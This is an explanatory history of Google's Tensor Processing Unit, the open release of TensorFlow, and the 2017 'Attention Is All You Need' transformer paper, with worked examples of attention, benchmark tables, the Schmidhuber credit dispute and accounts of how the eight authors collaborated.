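The new system nearly failed because it was too slow. In February 2016 it took 10 seconds to translate a ten-word sentence. The Translate team slowed the old service down for a few users and found that they noticed an eightfold delay but not a fivefold one. By May the Brain team had concluded that the system would never be fast enough without the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip that Google had designed for a different product.

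Google's engineers had discussed special chips since 2006, but decided that the few programs that needed them could run on spare data-centre capacity for almost nothing. They changed their minds in 2013. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) explains that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google would need to double its data centres to run the speech networks on ordinary processors. Lewis-Kraus says Dean showed executives this forecast in two slides.

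Google decided to buy graphics processors for training and to build its own chip for inference, or running a trained network for users. The company wanted ten times the performance per dollar of a graphics processor. The engineers designed, tested, built and installed the chip in 15 months, leaving out anything that might delay it. They put it on a card that fits an ordinary server and gave it about a dozen instructions.

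The TPU does a network's multiplications and additions in a grid of 256 by 256 cells, each of which can do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. The chip first loads parameters into the cells, where they stay for the whole calculation. Inputs then enter from the left and move one cell to the right each cycle, while running totals move down the columns.

If a column holds the parameters 4 and 5, and the inputs are 3 and 2, the top cell multiplies 3 by 4 and passes 12 down. The cell below multiplies 2 by 5, adds the 12, and passes on 22, the total for one unit of the network. The 3 and the 2 move on to the next column, which holds another unit's parameters. The chip therefore fetches each input from memory once and can use it as many as 256 times. This saves a lot of energy, because fetching uses much more than arithmetic does. At 700 million ticks a second, the 65,536 cells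 can do about 92 trillion multiplications and additions a second.

The cells are small because they work on 8-bit whole numbers, which have only 256 possible values. Multiplying such numbers takes about a sixth of the energy and chip area needed for 16-bit fractional numbers. To fit the translation network to the chip, Wu and colleagues scaled each row of parameters so that the largest became 127, and rounded the rest. For example, in a row whose largest parameter is 0.5, a parameter of 0.2 becomes 51. The rounding did not measurably reduce translation quality, with BLEU scores of 31.20 on an ordinary processor and 31.21 on the TPU.

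Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel server processor and an Nvidia K80 graphics processor, both in Google's data centres at the time. They used six of Google's own programs, two for each type of network. The table gives speeds as multiples of the Intel chip's.

| Type of network | Share of TPU use, July 2016 | Nvidia K80 | TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 61% | 2.5 and 0.3 | 41.0 and 18.5 |
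| Recurrent (LSTM) | 29% | 0.4 and 1.2 | 3.5 and 1.2 |
| Convolutional | 5% | 1.6 and 2.7 | 40.3 and 71.0 |

Averaged over the six programs, the TPU was 15 to 30 times as fast as the other two chips, with 30 to 80 times the performance per watt. The K80 graphics processor did badly partly because it works best on large batches, which take too long to collect and process when users are waiting. One of the programs had to answer almost every request within 7 milliseconds, and under that limit the K80 reached 37 per cent of its top speed and the TPU 80 per cent.

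The energy figures somewhat overstate the TPU's advantage because they leave out the power used by the server that holds the card. Including the server reduces the advantage over the Intel chip to between 17 and 34 times. Jouppi and colleagues also ran the Intel chip on fractional numbers in most tests. They estimated that whole-number arithmetic would have cut the TPU's lead from 41–83 times to 12–24 times, not counting the server. Even a 12-fold lead was a strong result for a first chip built in a hurry.

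Recurrent networks, including the one used in Translate, gained the least from the TPU because their parameters do not fit in the chip's own memory. The grid stood idle for well over half the time while more parameters were loaded. Wu and colleagues found that the TPU ran the translation system 3.4 times as fast as a server with two Intel processors and about eight times as fast as one with the K80 added. Schuster said in his talk that translation time fell from 10 seconds to 0.2 seconds per sentence in two months. If the chip made translation only three or four times as fast, better software must have supplied most of that fiftyfold gain.

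The software work included making the chip usable. Wu spent two months with a hardware engineer working out why the translation system failed on it. A company that bought its chips from a supplier could not easily have done this. Google employed both the chip designers and the researchers and ran a service with half a billion users, an arrangement its research managers had praised in 2012.

### Giving away TensorFlow

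Google's engineers wrote the translation system in TensorFlow, the successor to DistBelief. A developer describes a network as a graph of operations, and TensorFlow divides the operations among the available processors. The same program can run on a phone or on hundreds of machines with little change, according to Abadi, Agarwal and colleagues (2015), in *TensorFlow*. DistBelief had a single built-in way of managing shared parameters, but TensorFlow let developers choose their own so that they could try new training methods, according to Abadi, Barham and colleagues (2016), in a second paper called *TensorFlow*.

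Willis (2015) noted in *TensorFlow* that Google had kept DistBelief to itself. In November 2015 Google released TensorFlow under a licence that let anyone, including competitors, use and change the code. Google wrote in *TensorFlow*, its post for general readers, that it did this so people could exchange ideas faster "through working code rather than just research papers".

Google also had its own interests in sharing TensorFlow. After MapReduce, outsiders had adopted Hadoop, which Google did not use. With TensorFlow, they could build on the same code as Google's own staff. New recruits would know the tools, and Google could use outsiders' methods without spending two months translating them, as it had with Le's. TensorFlow programs also moved easily to the TPU, which helped once Google began renting out the chips. By 2016 researchers were using TensorFlow widely.

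In return, Google gave up whatever lead the software had given it. Rivals got free use of a system that had taken a large team to write. Releasing it did not secure Google a lasting position either, because PyTorch, a free alternative from Facebook, later became the usual choice among researchers.

The loss was probably small compared with what Google kept. In June 2016 the Chinese search company Baidu published a translation system much like Google's, with scores that Google had reached in February and March. Baidu did not need Google's code because the methods were already public. Google still had the TPU and ten years of translation data, 100 to 1,000 times as much as the largest public collection. In Teece's terms, Google gave away the part that was easy to copy and kept the complementary assets.

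### Reading in order

The first TPU was not used for training, which still ran on Nvidia's graphics processors. Training the English-to-French system on public data took six days on 96 of them. On Google's own data, a week of training covered only 15 per cent of the available English–French sentences, according to Schuster, so the company had far more text than it could use.

Adding processors helped only up to a point. Google ran 12 copies of the network on different sentences, using the Downpour method from DistBelief, but each extra copy increased the number of corrections that arrived out of date. Wu and colleagues also split each copy across eight processors, one for each layer.

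A network of eight layers that read from left to right needs 240 steps to process a 30-word sentence on a single processor, one for each word in each layer. With eight processors, each layer can start as soon as the previous one has finished the first word, and the last layer finishes after 37 steps. A ninth processor would have no layer to run, and each layer must still go through the 30 words in order. Machines can divide the arithmetic within a step, but they then spend much of their time exchanging results, as they did with DistBelief's speech network.

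The need to keep the processors busy also restricted the design. Reading a sentence in both directions gives a better summary of each word, but a layer that reads backwards must reach the start of the sentence before the next layer can begin. Wu and colleagues used both directions only in the bottom layer, because using them in every layer would have limited each copy of the model to two processors. They also ran attention from the bottom of the decoder, since running it from the top would have forced the decoder's layers to wait for one another.

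Attention had already given the decoder direct access to every word of the original sentence, without a chain of summaries in between, so it was natural to ask whether the chain was still necessary. In December 2017 Schuster's list of what would come next included two kinds of network without recurrence. One processed the words through small sliding windows, and the other, which Google researchers had published that June, used attention alone.

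## How the transformer works and what the 2017 paper showed

In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and six colleagues (2017) presented Google's transformer as a translation system with an encoder and a decoder, like the one Google Translate had adopted the year before. They removed the recurrent layers from both halves and used attention alone.

In the Montreal system, attention linked the decoder to the English words. The transformer also uses attention within a sentence, so that each word's list of numbers takes in information from the words around it, which researchers call self-attention. *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017), a post on Google's research blog by one of the eight, explains it with the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". A recurrent network can connect "bank" with "river" only by reading every word between them, and the more steps that takes,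 the harder the connection is to learn. The transformer compares "bank" with all the other words at once, so "river" can get a large weight in a single step.

### Queries, keys and values

The standard version of the network represents each word as a list of 512 numbers. It multiplies this list by three grids of learned parameters to get three shorter lists, which Vaswani and colleagues call the query, the key and the value. The query represents the information a word needs, and the network compares it with the keys of all the words. The value is what a word contributes when its key matches.

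To score a match, the network takes the dot product of a query and a key, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The whole operation is one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, with one row per word, and d_k is the number of entries in a key. QKᵀ is a table of scores for every query against every key. Softmax turns these scores into weights, as in the Montreal group's method, by taking exponentials and dividing by their total. Multiplying the weights by V gives each word a weighted average of the values.

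Suppose a word has the query (1, 0), and the sentence has three words with the keys and values below. Since d_k is 2, the network divides each dot product by √2, about 1.41.

| Key | Value | Dot product | Divided by √2 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 10 | 1 | 0.71 | 2.03 | 0.40 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| (1, 1) | 5 | 1 | 0.71 | 2.03 | 0.40 |

The output is 0.40 × 10 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.40 × 5, which is about 6.0. The second word's key does not match the query at all, but the word still gets a fifth of the weight because an exponential is never zero. In a real network each value is a list of 64 numbers, and the same three weights apply to every number in the list.

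Dividing by √d_k hardly matters in this example, where the weights without it would be 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The keys in the 2017 model have 64 entries, though, and if those entries are independent with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, a dot product has a variance of 64 and is typically about 8 in size. Scores of 8 and 0 give weights of 0.9997 and 0.0003. Small changes to the parameters then barely change the weights, so the slope of the error, which training uses to adjust the parameters, is close to zero. After division by 8 the scores are 1 and 0, and the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Vaswani and colleagues only suspected that this was why plain dot products did badly with long keys. The Montreal group's small scoring network did not have that problem, but dot products are much faster to compute because chip makers and programmers have spent decades speeding up matrix multiplication.

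If "it" needs its noun from one place and its verb from another, a single weighted average blends the two. The transformer therefore runs eight attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own three grids of parameters. It joins their outputs into one list of 512 numbers and multiplies that by a final grid. Each head works with lists an eighth as long as the full one, so eight heads take about as much computation as one full-size head.

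Uszkoreit showed what a head can detect with two sentences, one where "it" refers to an animal and one where it refers to a street. The French words for animal and street have different genders, so a translator has to know which noun is meant. Google Translate's model at the time got at least one of the sentences wrong. The transformer got both right, and its attention weights from "it" shifted to the correct noun in each. However, Google chose the example, and attention weights only partly explain why a network produces a given word.

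### Word order and the rest of the network

Attention by itself takes no account of order. If someone shuffled the words of a sentence, each word would get exactly the same weighted average as before, and "dog bites man" would be the same as "man bites dog". So before the first layer the network adds a second list of 512 numbers to each word's list, which depends only on the word's position:

PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/512))

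PE(pos, 2i+1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/512))

Each pair of numbers acts like the hand of a clock. The fastest pair is (0, 1) at position 0, (0.84, 0.54) at position 1 and (0.91, −0.42) at position 2. Each later pair turns more slowly, and the slowest takes about 63,000 words to go round once. Moving five words along turns a given hand by the same angle wherever it starts, and Vaswani and colleagues guessed that this would help the network learn about relative positions. They also tried letting the network learn its own position lists, which worked equally well, but kept the sines because they might work better on sentences longer than any in training. Some later networks manage without any position signal, and *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (2025) examines this finding.

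After the attention step, each layer passes every word separately through a small ordinary network that expands its 512 numbers to 2,048, replaces the negative ones with zero, and shrinks the result back to 512. The transformer adds each step's input to its output, as the 2016 translation system did, and then rescales the numbers to keep them in a steady range. The encoder has six of these layers. The decoder has six more, each with an extra attention step that takes its queries from the decoder and its keys and values from the encoder. This extra step does the same job as the Montreal group's attention.

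The decoder must also be kept from using later words. During training the program has the complete French translation, and a network with access to the next word would learn to copy it. The transformer sets the score of every later word to minus infinity, which gives those words zero weight because the exponential of minus infinity is zero. In the worked example, hiding the third word leaves weights of 0.67 and 0.33 and an output of 6.7.

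With the later words hidden, the program can predict every word of a known translation at the same time, which accounts for most of the training speed. When the transformer translates a new sentence, it has no known translation to use, so the decoder still writes one word at a time. Vaswani and colleagues listed "making generation less sequential" as a goal for future work.

### Why it suited Google's hardware

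For a sentence of n words, each represented by d numbers, attention in one layer takes on the order of n²d multiplications because it scores every word against every other. A recurrent layer takes on the order of nd² because it multiplies its running summary by a d-by-d grid of parameters at every word. By these estimates, attention takes fewer multiplications when n is smaller than d.

| Length of text | Attention, n²d | Recurrence, nd² | Cheaper |
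|---|---|---|---|
| 30 words | 0.46 million | 7.9 million | attention, by 17 times |
| 5,000 words | 12.8 billion | 1.3 billion | recurrence, by 10 times |

When d is 512, a self-attention layer and a recurrent layer need the same amount of computation for a 512-word text. Translation systems work on one sentence at a time, and sentences are much shorter than that, so self-attention needs less computation.

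The 17-fold figure is a bit misleading, though, because it leaves out the small network after each attention step. That network takes about 2 million multiplications per word, or 63 million for a 30-word sentence, which is roughly what a full LSTM layer of the same width needs. Parikh, Täckström and colleagues had already made the same calculation for a simpler network in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (2016). They concluded that the total work was the same as an LSTM's, but the machine could do it all at once.

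The transformer has the same advantage. An attention layer handles every word at once, so it takes a fixed number of steps for a sentence of any length. The transformer's encoder runs only six layers in sequence, while Google's 2016 encoder needed at least 37 successive steps for 30 words. Attention also carries information from the first word to the thirtieth in one step, whereas in a recurrent layer that information must pass through 29 updates.

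Google's first TPU sped up fully connected networks, which are little more than matrix multiplications, far more than recurrent ones. The transformer is also made almost entirely of matrix multiplications. Uszkoreit wrote that processing text word by word makes it hard for recurrent networks to take full advantage of TPUs and graphics processors.

Vaswani and colleagues ran their experiments on eight Nvidia P100 graphics processors in a single machine, which universities and start-ups could buy, and they put their code online. In Teece's terms, the transformer did not need a specialised asset that only Google owned. Google had many chips that suited it, but other organisations that could pay for suitable chips soon had them too.

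The drawback is that longer texts need more memory. A recurrent network's summary stays the same size however much it reads, while a transformer has to store a key and a value for every word so far. Irie and Gershman (2025) explain in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* that engineers therefore fix a maximum length, the context window, and the network ignores anything outside it. Vaswani and colleagues suggested letting each word attend only to nearby words in very long texts, but left that for later work.

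### The translation results

*Attention Is All You Need* reports tests of the transformer on two public translation datasets, with 4.5 million sentence pairs for English to German and 36 million for English to French. It compares the results with those of Google's own 2016 system and a Facebook network that Gehring, Auli and colleagues had published a month earlier in *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017). Like the transformer, Facebook's network has no recurrence, but it processes words through small sliding windows. Training computation is given in units of 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, and an ensemble is several separately trained copies of a network whose predictions are combined.

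| System | English–German BLEU | Cost | English–French BLEU | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google 2016 | 24.6 | 23 | 39.9 | 140 |
| Facebook | 25.2 | 9.6 | 40.5 | 150 |
| Google 2016, ensemble | 26.3 | 180 | 41.2 | 1,100 |
| Facebook, ensemble | 26.4 | 77 | 41.3 | 1,200 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 23 | 41.8 | 23 |

On English-to-German translation, the base model trained in 12 hours and beat every earlier model, including the ensembles. It used a seventh of the computation of Google's single 2016 network and a third of that of Facebook's. The big model trained in 3.5 days and scored two BLEU points more than the best ensemble. It used as much computation as Google's 2016 network and over twice as much as Facebook's, so the abstract's phrase "a small fraction of the training costs" is true of the big model only for French or in comparison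 with the ensembles.

The results for French were closer. The base model scored below both rivals, and Vaswani and colleagues reported three different scores for the big model. They give 41.8 in the abstract and the results table, 41.0 in the text, and 41.1 in the abstract listed with the conference papers, which also gives 27.5 for German. All three French scores are higher than that of any earlier single network. Only 41.8 is higher than the ensembles' scores, and then narrowly, since Gehring and colleagues had got 41.62 by combining ten models. The big model clearly took less computation to train, about a sixth of what either single rival needed.

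The paper's figures for training computation are estimates. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied the training time by the number of chips and by an estimate of each chip's speed, so the figures measure how much hardware the training tied up, not how many operations it performed. For French, Google's 2016 system had used 96 graphics processors for 6 days, or 576 chip-days, and Facebook's had used 8 for about 37 days, or 296. The transformer used 8 for 3.5 days, or 28. That is about a twentieth of the chip-days Google's system used, but the transformer ran on a newer chip, the P100, which they rated at more than three times the speed of the older ones. Allowing for that, the saving is about sixfold.

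"Attention Is All You Need" reported no ratings by human readers. In 2016, Google's raters had not noticed a gain of 0.8 BLEU points, so small gaps in BLEU should not count for much. A two-point gap on German is harder to dismiss. One reviewer for NIPS (2017), the conference that accepted the paper, asked for a test on long sentences, where direct connections between distant words ought to help most. The argument that they would help was good, but the published results don't isolate their effect.

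### Changing one part at a time

Vaswani and colleagues tested which parts mattered by retraining the base model many times with one thing changed each time, a method called ablation. They scored each version on a separate set of English–German sentences, on which the base model got 25.8.

| Change | BLEU |
|---|---|
| One head instead of eight | 24.9 |
| Sixteen heads | 25.8 |
| Thirty-two heads | 25.4 |
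| Two layers instead of six | 23.7 |
| Eight layers | 25.5 |
| Lists of 256 numbers per word instead of 512 | 24.5 |
| Lists of 1,024 numbers per word | 26.0 |
| No dropout | 24.6 |
| Learned position signals | 25.7 |
| Big model (213 million parameters instead of 65 million) | 26.4 |

Dropout means switching off units at random during training so that the network cannot simply memorise its examples. Several of these differences are only a few tenths of a point, and the reviewer who asked for the long-sentence test also asked for significance tests here. The larger gaps are probably real. Multiple heads help, and so does size, though modestly. A model with more than three times the parameters, trained for three times as many steps, scored 0.6 points higher.

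These experiments mostly show how to tune a transformer. None replaced attention with recurrence while keeping everything else the same, and none removed the position signals or the small network after each attention step. The title "Attention Is All You Need" therefore claims more than the tests could establish. Attention was enough to replace recurrence, but the full design also needed some older parts.

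Vaswani and colleagues ran one experiment outside translation, on constituency parsing, which means splitting a sentence into nested phrases. Specialists had spent decades building programs for this task. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many of the true phrases a program finds with how many of its phrases are true. Trained on 40,000 sentences from the Wall Street Journal, a four-layer transformer scored 91.3, against 88.3 for an earlier recurrent sequence-to-sequence network and 91.7 for the best specialised parser. With some 17 million more sentences it reached 92.7. The paper says only one earlier parser had done better, but its table also lists a recurrent network trained on several tasks at 93.0. This was a very good result for a translation system with hardly any adjustment, and the paper's best evidence that the design might be useful for other tasks.

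### From translation to language models

Nobody reading the paper in 2017 could have learned from it that a transformer would hold a conversation or write a computer program. Its two translation tests and its parsing test all had a definite answer, and its largest network had 213 million parameters. Language models, which predict the next word of a text, were then mostly components inside speech recognisers and translation systems. They were a lively research topic, and several groups soon tried the transformer on them, according to *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*

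Some later models use only half of the transformer. A decoder without an encoder uses masked attention to predict each word from the ones before it, so it can learn from any text, without matching pairs of sentences. OpenAI's GPT models are decoders of this kind, and Google's BERT is an encoder alone. Eight years after the 2017 paper, Irie and Gershman still call the transformer the "de facto standard" for processing sequences.

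Vaswani and colleagues expected the design to spread and planned to try it on images, audio and video. But the evidence that it keeps improving with far more text and parameters came from later work, much of it outside Google. In 2017, a Google manager could reasonably have read the paper as describing a better and cheaper engine for Google Translate.

### Earlier networks without recurrence

Google researchers had already dropped recurrence once, for a smaller problem. Parikh and colleagues, including Uszkoreit, built a network to determine whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It matches up the words of the two sentences by attention, compares each matched pair separately, and adds up the results. With 382,000 parameters, it classified 86.3 per cent of the test sentence pairs correctly, the same as an LSTM-based network with 3.4 million. Letting the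 words of each sentence attend to one another first, with a small adjustment for distance, raised accuracy to 86.8 per cent.

The small network handled word order poorly. Given "The horses pull the carriage, holding people and a dog, through the rain", both versions incorrectly labelled as true a claim that horses were riding in a carriage pulled by a dog. The transformer's position signals and six layers of attention address this kind of problem.

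Facebook's network, by Gehring and colleagues, was even closer to the transformer. It already used dot-product attention in every decoder layer, added position signals to the words, and added each layer's input to its output. With its quickest search setting, it translated about 6,000 sentences in 142 seconds on an ordinary 48-core server, while Google's 2016 system took 384 seconds on a TPU. But it still relied on sliding windows to connect words within a sentence, and 15 layers of them covered only 25 words. Replacing the windows with attention removed that limit.

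So by mid-2017 at least two companies were about to abandon recurrence, and if Google had not published the transformer, someone else would probably have developed something similar within a few years. One of the conference's reviewers, who had rebuilt the network to check it, wrote that "none of the underlying techniques here are strikingly novel in themselves" but still called the combination a major achievement. That assessment seems right. Vaswani and colleagues credited most of these predecessors, including Parikh's network and Facebook's.

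### Schmidhuber's claim

*Attention Is All You Need* did not credit Jürgen Schmidhuber for attention, and he has objected ever since. The paper does cite the LSTM, which he co-invented. Schmidhuber's *Deep Learning* (2019), an essay he was still revising in 2026, traces many of the basic ideas of modern AI to his group's work at the Technical University of Munich in 1990 and 1991. One of these was a pair of networks in which a slow one learns to change the parameters of a fast one while it is reading. He now describes this as the first kind of transformer, developed 26 years before the 2017 paper.

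There is real mathematics behind the claim. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that if one removes the softmax from attention, what remains is the 1991 method of updating the fast network. The worked example shows why. Without softmax or scaling, the output is each value times its dot product, added up: 10 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 5 × 1 = 15. The same number comes out if the program first multiplies each value by its key and adds the results,

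10 × (1, 0) + 0 × (0, 1) + 5 × (1, 1) = (15, 5),

and only then takes the dot product with the query (1, 0), which is again 15. The pair (15, 5) is the fast network's parameters. It stays the same size however many words go into it, so the program can forget the individual keys and values, and the cost grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square.

Softmax blocks this shortcut because the exponential has to apply to each score separately, so the program must keep every key. The transformer therefore needs a lot of memory and computation on long texts, but it also works better. According to Schlag and colleagues, a fixed-size memory with keys of d numbers can hold at most d items without mixing them up. The example has three items and keys of two numbers, so they already overlap. Irie and Gershman explain that softmax lets the network pick sharply among many stored items,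 and that simple versions without it lag well behind in practice, though improved ones do better. The 1991 method also used the input itself instead of a separate query. Schmidhuber co-wrote the proof and Irie worked on both papers, but anyone can check the algebra.

Some of the quarrel has been over the word "attention", which is not a very important point because the name doesn't change the method. After the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote about where the idea came from, Schmidhuber pointed to his own 1992 paper on fast weights. Turing Post's *Who came up with the term "attention"?* found that the word does not appear in that paper. Schmidhuber did write of "internal spotlights of attention" in 1993, as Schlag and colleagues mention.

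Schmidhuber restated the whole case in June 2026 in *Munich 1991*, which has a preface by David Ha, a former Google Brain researcher. In *Five Months in Munich*, a reply written with some help from AI, the blogger akmaier accepts that the unnormalised form of attention dates from the early 1990s and that people should cite it. But akmaier argues that the 2017 paper contributed a particular combination of scaled attention, heads, position signals, normalisation and training method that worked on real text. Computing was also far more expensive in 1991, so the Munich group could hardly have tried their idea on 36 million sentence pairs.

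This is fair as a complaint about citation but weaker as a claim to have invented the transformer, whose attention mechanism can be traced through references to the Montreal paper. Dzmitry Bahdanau, that paper's first author, has a better claim than most to credit for the transformer's origins, and he has been generous about sharing it. In a reply to Karpathy that Turing Post quotes, he admitted he had not foreseen that attention could be a network's core operation. When the transformer paper came out, he "immediately declared to labmates that RNNs [recurrent networks] are dead".

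## How eight people at Google came to write the paper

Jakob Uszkoreit had lost confidence in recurrent networks about two years before the transformer paper came out. He joined Google as an intern in 2005, worked on translation, and gave up his PhD to stay, because at the time hardly anyone outside Google could run an algorithm on a thousand machines. He told the podcast of a16z, a venture-capital firm, that recurrent networks could not get through even Google's translation data, and that the company's search engine supplied a thousand to ten thousand times as much text, trillions of words in all.

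Uszkoreit and his colleagues tried much cruder networks on the search data. Some treated a text as a "bag of words", averaging the lists of numbers for its words and ignoring their order. Such a network cannot distinguish "show me all the restaurants nearby except Italian" from "show me all the Italian restaurants except nearby". Adding pairs of neighbouring words helps a little, but it misses links between distant words, and a German sentence can keep its verb until the end. The crude networks still beat the recurrent ones because they trained 10 to 20 times as fast, sometimes 100 times, and so could learn from far more text.

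Uszkoreit wanted a network that kept this speed and could still connect distant words. The small attention network he built with Parikh in 2016 was a step towards it. He also made a linguistic argument in *The AI Pioneer Developing New Kinds of Medicine* (2025), an interview on the podcast What's Your Problem. People write words in a single order, he said, but do not understand them in that order, and even their eyes jump back and forth as they read. He admitted to a16z that arguments from introspection are tricky, and the training speeds are certainly the better evidence.

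### A manager with nothing to lose

Few people were looking for a replacement for recurrence. Llion Jones, another of the eight, recalled in his talk *How competition is stifling AI breakthroughs* (2026) that most papers of the time rearranged the gates and layers of recurrent networks for small gains.

Illia Polosukhin, who took the risk, was already leaving Google. He managed a good part of Uszkoreit's organisation and had decided to found a start-up, but his co-founder was not ready. He handed his team to another manager and had a few months left with access to Google's computers and no duties. Uszkoreit told the podcast What's Your Problem that Polosukhin had "nothing to lose", and that this attitude made others keener to join.

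According to NBC Chicago, Polosukhin went back to his desk after a brainstorming lunch and built "what may have been the very first transformer". In the paper's note on contributions, the eight credit the first models to Ashish Vaswani "with Illia". Both accounts could be true if Polosukhin made a quick prototype, but the note is more reliable because it dates from 2017 and the lunch story from 2024. Uszkoreit remembers many months of work before the results suggested that the transformer was more than a curiosity.

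Vaswani joined Google Brain in 2016. As a doctoral student at the University of Southern California (USC), he had worked on neural language models and built a computer with graphics processors when few people around him saw the point, according to *USC Alumni Paved Path for ChatGPT* (Dawson, 2023), an article on the university's website. Niki Parmar, a master's student there, met him when he gave a guest lecture on neural networks. She joined Google straight after graduating and worked on question answering and on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. She and Vaswani worked in different parts of the company but were already friends.

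Noam Shazeer, who had been at Google since 2000, joined the project by chance. In *AI Transformed*, an interview with the AI newsletter The Batch, he says he heard colleagues in the hallway saying "Let's replace LSTMs with attention" and answered "Heck yeah!" He had his own complaint about LSTMs, the recurrent networks that Google Translate used. Modern chips do arithmetic much faster than they move data, so a chip that multiplies one word's numbers by a grid of parameters spends 99 per cent of its time reading the grid from memory.

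Suppose the grid has 512 rows and 512 columns, or about 262,000 numbers. A recurrent network reading one sentence uses each number once per word. A transformer applies the grid to all 30 words of a sentence together, so it uses each number it fetches in 30 multiplications. A recurrent network can match that only by reading 30 sentences at once, and the intermediate results take up memory that could otherwise hold a bigger model or longer texts.

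Shazeer was also giving up a lead in recurrent translation networks. Earlier in 2017 he had been first author of a paper on one that switches on only some of its parts for each word. It scored 26.0 on English to German and 40.6 on English to French, the best results of any earlier single network compared in "Attention Is All You Need".

Łukasz Kaiser had already worked on networks that process a whole text in parallel. In "Can Active Memory Replace Attention?" (2016), he and Samy Bengio studied another mechanism, active memory, as an alternative to attention. A year later he was helping to develop the transformer, which uses attention in place of recurrence and convolution. Aidan Gomez, a University of Toronto student, was an intern at Brain.

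### Who did what

The contribution note is short and unusually specific. The table follows it, with the affiliation that each person gave.

| Person | Affiliation in the paper | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Jakob Uszkoreit | Google Research | Proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention and started the effort to test it |
| Ashish Vaswani | Google Brain | Designed and built the first models with Polosukhin; worked on every aspect |
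| Illia Polosukhin | None, only a private email address | Designed and built the first models with Vaswani |
| Noam Shazeer | Google Brain | Proposed scaled dot-product attention, multiple heads and the sine position signals; worked on nearly every detail |
| Niki Parmar | Google Research | Built, tuned and tested "countless model variants" |
| Llion Jones | Google Research | Wrote the initial code, the fast version for running the trained network, and the visualisations; tried other variants |
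| Łukasz Kaiser | Google Brain | Designed and wrote parts of Tensor2Tensor, the code that replaced the original |
| Aidan Gomez | University of Toronto | Worked on Tensor2Tensor with Kaiser |

The note opens with "Equal contribution. Listing order is random." The eight gave no reason for this, but the table suggests one. Readers of AI papers usually give most of the credit to the first name, and ordering the names by contribution would have meant ranking the original idea against the first working model, the attention formula and the software. Uszkoreit told a16z that the paper did not come from one big spark and that all the contributions were necessary. He doubted that anyone was a leading expert in all the skills involved.

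Readers still ranked the eight. Vaswani's name happened to come first, and Dawson calls him the paper's first author. NVIDIA calls him the lead author in a post about a public discussion with seven of the eight in March 2024. He did a large share of the work, but his place in the list is not evidence of that.

The accounts also disagree about who named the transformer. VentureBeat, reporting Jones's talk, credits Jones, while the host of What's Your Problem credits Uszkoreit. Jones explained the paper's title at the NVIDIA event by saying that the team "had very recently started throwing bits of the model away" and was surprised to see the results improve. The published experiments cannot confirm this, because they start from the finished design, and every reduction in its heads, layers or size lowered the score. The improvements Jones remembers must have come earlier, when the model still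 had parts that the final version lacks.

The eight researchers' recollections are least reliable on how much they expected of the transformer. Vaswani told Dawson in 2023 that he had wanted "a universal model" for every kind of data, and Gomez said at the NVIDIA event that this goal was there "on day zero". Both spoke after ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI built on a transformer, had become widely known. But Shazeer told The Batch that he had been "very pleasantly surprised" by how well a transformer trained once could serve for many tasks.

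Some evidence from 2017 supports Vaswani and Gomez. The paper mentions plans for images, audio and video, and its software was called Tensor2Tensor. A tensor is an array of numbers of any kind, so the name would be odd for a program that only translates sentences. Uszkoreit says that by December the group had early models that generated images, but not yet very well, and prototypes for genomic data and protein structure. The eight seem to have expected the design to handle many kinds of data, though Uszkoreit says ChatGPT's popularity still surprised him.

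### Finishing the paper

According to Uszkoreit, the results were still improving quickly when the group wrote the paper. The model had first beaten every other single network on one language pair, and the group realised they had something special when the model did the same on several pairs with about a tenth of the computation. The published saving is smaller. Compared with Shazeer's earlier network, the strongest single competitor, the base model used about a sixth of the computation for German and the big model about a fifth for French.

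Kaiser and Gomez spent "countless long days" on Tensor2Tensor, which according to the note greatly improved the results and sped up the research. The team seems to have been working to a deadline, though perhaps not one set by management. The paper gives two different scores for its big model on the same French test, which looks like a result of rushing to finish.

Interest grew over the summer and autumn. When the group presented its poster at the NIPS conference in December, the crowd stayed so late that security had to clear the hall. Uszkoreit told What's Your Problem that some of the field's greats came by to say the work was cool. By then, he says, one graphics processor could do what had taken eight in June, though the paper still describes eight.

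### The conditions at Google

The affiliations in the paper are good evidence that staff could work across teams, because they date from the time and nobody printed them to make a point about management. Three people came from Brain, three from Google Research, one from a university, and one had been a manager until shortly before. Uszkoreit signed Google's announcement as a software engineer in Natural Language Understanding, a different group from Brain.

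Nobody needed permission to start the project. The main source for this is Jones, who described in a talk a "very organic, bottom-up kind of project" that grew out of lunches and whiteboard sketches, with no pressure from managers to pick particular topics or publish a set number of papers. Jones has an interest in this account, since he runs research at a start-up, Sakana AI, and said in the same talk that offering such freedom helps it recruit. But Polosukhin's story supports it, as his last months at Google were hardly planned.

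A misquotation has made the project sound more aimless than it was. VentureBeat reported Jones as saying that "we didn't actually have a good idea" but that they were free to work. In the transcript of the talk, he says that when they felt they did have a good idea, they were free to spend time on it, which is much easier for a company to justify than letting people work without one.

Shared code helped, though Kaiser and Gomez wrote much of the library, Tensor2Tensor, during the project. Google supplied TensorFlow, on which the library was built, and paid people who could spend months writing research software. Uszkoreit valued Tensor2Tensor because it contained fast, well-made versions of many existing techniques, work that earns little credit in a university.

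The group also had computing power when it wanted it, but the published experiments did not need much. One machine could have repeated all the published translation work in about 17 days. The base model and its 18 variations would take nine and a half days, at about 12 hours each, and the big German model and the two French models another seven and a half. The unpublished work certainly took more computing, since Parmar alone tested "countless" versions.

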